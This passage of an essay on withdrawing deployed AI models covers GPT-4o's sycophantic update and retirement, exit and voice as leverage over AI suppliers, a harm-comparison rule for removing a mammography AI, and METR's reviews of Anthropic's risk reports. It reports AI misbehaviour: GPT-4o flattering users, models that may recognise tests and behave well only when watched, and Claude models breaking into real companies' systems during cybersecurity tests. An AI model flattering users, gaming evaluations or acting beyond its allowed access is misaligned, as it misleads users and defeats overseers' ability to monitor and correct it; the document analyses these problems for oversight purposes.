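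Developers have withdrawn models quickly. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic messages, and Meta pulled Galactica, which made things up, after three days. But little depended on either, and O'Brien and colleagues worried that companies would become less willing to withdraw models once many applications depended on them.

Anthropic has since loosened its promises. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports a dispute about the third version of the company's safety policy. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, says it abandons Anthropic's commitment to unilaterally slow down or stop if it can't give enough assurance about the risks. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defends the change as necessary for flexibility and argues that a responsible company has far more influence on the industry if it stays at the frontier.

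If a developer shut down a faulty model and its customers moved to a rival's model with the same fault, the developer would lose the business and the harm would continue. This is a reason to keep withdrawal promises flexible, but the more flexible a promise is, the less customers can learn from it about what would make the company withdraw a model.

After an update made GPT-4o flatter users, OpenAI promised to treat problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a launch, even when it couldn't measure them precisely. The promise covers new releases but not models already in use.

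Governments can also limit a developer's freedom to withdraw a model. O'Brien and colleagues advise developers to keep a contractual right to restrict a model. But under the presidential memo of June 2026, a supplier needs prior approval to disable a model that the US military depends on, even if it has found a dangerous fault in the model.

### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI launched GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. The April 2025 update added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The update looked good in standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for flattery and released the update anyway. The company said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on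 short-term feedback.

The uneasy testers had noticed something but could not stop the release, so the first condition partly held and the second failed. OpenAI rolled the update back within days.

In August 2025 OpenAI launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, and the company restored it for paying subscribers, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). Some people had grown attached to the model, which was known for its people-pleasing replies. OpenAI (2026) later said that some subscribers wanted more time to move work such as generating creative ideas off GPT-4o, and that they preferred its conversational style.

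On 29 January 2026 OpenAI gave 15 days' notice that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. TechRadar reported renewed anger, although OpenAI believed that two newer models, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, had resolved most of the complaints. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions*, described people trying to recreate the model. Software developers could still use GPT-4o through OpenAI's programming interface, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. One chat version was due to leave that interface too, but VentureBeat reported that developers had about three months' notice.

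OpenAI justified the retirement by saying that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o on a given day. That is 100,000 people for every 100 million users. The percentage may understate how attached people were, because it may be a share of all ChatGPT users, including those on the free plan, who had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August.

Users' attachment to a model makes it hardest to withdraw when they like its fault. People who enjoyed GPT-4o's eagerness to please had a reason to defend the trait that had worried OpenAI in April. A developer can make the change easier by giving the replacement a similar personality, as OpenAI seems to have done, but the replacement may then keep some of the fault.

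Still, the protest of August 2025 is weak evidence that users can block a withdrawal made for safety. OpenAI was replacing GPT-4o with a newer product and had little to lose by giving way. It might have refused if GPT-4o had been helping people to make weapons. OpenAI did retire the model on its second attempt, six months later, which shows that users' objections need not stop a withdrawal permanently. But a model with a dangerous fault might have to be withdrawn the same day.

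### Exit as bargaining power

The option to leave can improve a system even if nobody uses it. In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman wrote that customers of an organisation that is getting worse can leave, which he called exit, or complain, which he called voice. Loyal customers tend to stay longer and complain before leaving, and their complaints carry more weight if the organisation believes they could leave.

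Suppose the benefits office asks its supplier to correct a fault that affects disabled claimants. The repair would cost the supplier $200,000, and losing the office would cost it $450,000 in profit. If the supplier thinks there is a 10% chance that the office would leave over the fault, ignoring the request costs it $45,000 on average, so it has no financial reason to make the repair. The repair pays for itself once that chance is above about 44%. A successful removal drill could persuade the supplier that the office is serious about leaving.

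But exit can weaken voice. Hirschman's example was the Nigerian railways, which remained inefficient despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to demand improvements switched to lorries, and the railways could do without their money because the state covered the losses.

He also noticed that competition can fail when every firm has the same defect. Each firm loses unhappy customers to its rivals and gains equally unhappy ones from them, so no firm's sales fall. If AI suppliers share a weakness, their customers could switch back and forth for years without pressuring any supplier to fix it.

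A credible threat to leave gives a customer leverage, whatever the customer wants. The Pentagon's ability to use other suppliers put pressure on Anthropic to drop its limits on military use. Anthropic kept the limits and lost the work. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei lists the dispute among the costly choices the company has made for safety. A supplier with less money might have given in. Rules that make suppliers easier to leave would therefore help a hospital that wants stricter safeguards, but also a customer that wants them removed.

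Subscribers used the same kind of pressure to keep GPT-4o when OpenAI wanted to withdraw it. People harmed by a system they didn't choose and don't pay for, such as benefit claimants, can't make a comparable threat. If Kulveit and colleagues are right that institutions will need people less, even customers and workers may lose some of their leverage.

### When removing AI does harm

A Swedish trial of about 106,000 women compared breast screening by radiologists using AI with the usual reading by two radiologists (Gommers and colleagues, 2026, *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*). Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and AI led to no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but that difference could be due to chance.

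A clinic that withdrew a working system like this one would miss about seven more of every 100 cancers at screening. Some of the seven might never have become dangerous, so the number of women harmed would probably be smaller. Interim results showed a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer (2026), so a clinic that had reduced its staff to match would also need 79% more reading time to go back (100 ÷ 56). If it couldn't find enough radiologists, some women would have to wait.

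Now suppose the clinic suspects that an update has made its AI miss a certain type of tumour. Let *p* be the probability that the fault is real, *H* the extra harm a faulty system would do before anyone could confirm the fault, and *L* the harm of working without the system for the same period. The clinic suffers *L* if it removes the AI, whether or not the fault is real. If it keeps the AI, the expected harm is *p* × *H*. It should therefore remove the system only if

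*p* × *H* > *L*, or *p* > *L* ÷ *H*

Suppose the faulty AI would find only 60 of every 100 cancers, while a working system finds 80.5. *H* is then the difference, 20.5 missed cancers. *L* depends on what the clinic would use instead. The first row below uses the trial's result, and the other two use invented detection rates.

| Alternative | Cancers found per 100 | *L* | Remove the AI if the chance of a fault is above |
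|---|---|---|---|
| Two practised radiologists | 73.8 | 6.7 | 33% |
| An earlier version of the AI | 78 | 2.5 | 12% |
| Radiologists out of practice | 65 | 15.5 | 76% |

If the radiologists were out of practice, the clinic would do less harm by keeping a system with a 60% chance of being faulty than by switching it off. Lost skill can therefore make it better to keep a system that is probably broken, as well as making removal difficult. If the clinic has an earlier version of the AI that is known to work, it can switch off the current one on a much weaker suspicion of a fault.

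The rule can also justify a temporary suspension. If a one-week test would settle the question, the clinic only needs to compare the harms during that week, plus any damage from stopping and restarting. Narrow restrictions also reduce *L*. For example, the clinic could keep using the AI but have a second radiologist read every scan.

For harms that nobody can undo, *H* may be enormous. If a fault could do 1,000 times as much harm as a shutdown, a probability above one in 1,000 would justify the shutdown. It is hard to know whether the probability is that high. Cotra says there is no settled way to measure whether powerful AI systems might try to undermine human control, and that training may have taught models only to do well on the tests.

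### Faults that nobody notices

In August 2026 Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models as low. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that claim for METR, which evaluates AI models, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited abilities rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. That reassurance will weaken as models become more capable.

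METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that its methods would have revealed a higher risk. Some examples left out of the public version also suggested that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders could tell. The review was fairly light, since METR relied entirely on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication of the review, but it did not remove anything.

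A trigger for withdrawal is useless if a company can pass it without noticing. In a later review with much more access, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models were low. But METR also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

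Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) considers catastrophic harm from known misalignment inside the company likely to be mitigated if the harm is reversible. It rates mitigation as only "somewhat likely" when misalignment is widespread in a model and unknown to the company. The report also warns that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, which would make good behaviour in a test weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere.

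Even ordinary safeguards can fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post about the company's report, describes how a gap in the company's automated screening for chemical and biological dangers went undetected for eleven months.

Anthropic was also slow to find cases in which its models had broken into real companies' systems during cybersecurity tests. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected the models to the internet. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company searched about 141,000 test records and found three incidents, which it announced in July. The search had missed a set of records, and in August the company found a fourth incident in that set, dating from January. It then searched 481 million records, had its model Claude review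 the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and found no others as serious.

The January break-in involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. In March, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk that Opus 4.6 would commit sabotage. Neither organisation could have accounted for the break-in, because nobody discovered it for another five months. OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's flattery in two days partly because huge numbers of users were seeing it, whereas the break-in was hidden in test records that users couldn't see.

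The benefits office could miss a rare fault in the same way. Suppose its AI system wrongly refuses one claim in 1,000, or five a week, always from people with a particular disability. The weekly check of 200 decisions would have about an 18% chance of including any of them, and a single extra error would hardly ever bring the total to the threshold of ten. After six months, the system would have wrongly refused 130 people while every check looked normal. The office might find the pattern sooner by sorting appeals by type of disability, if enough of the 130 appealed.
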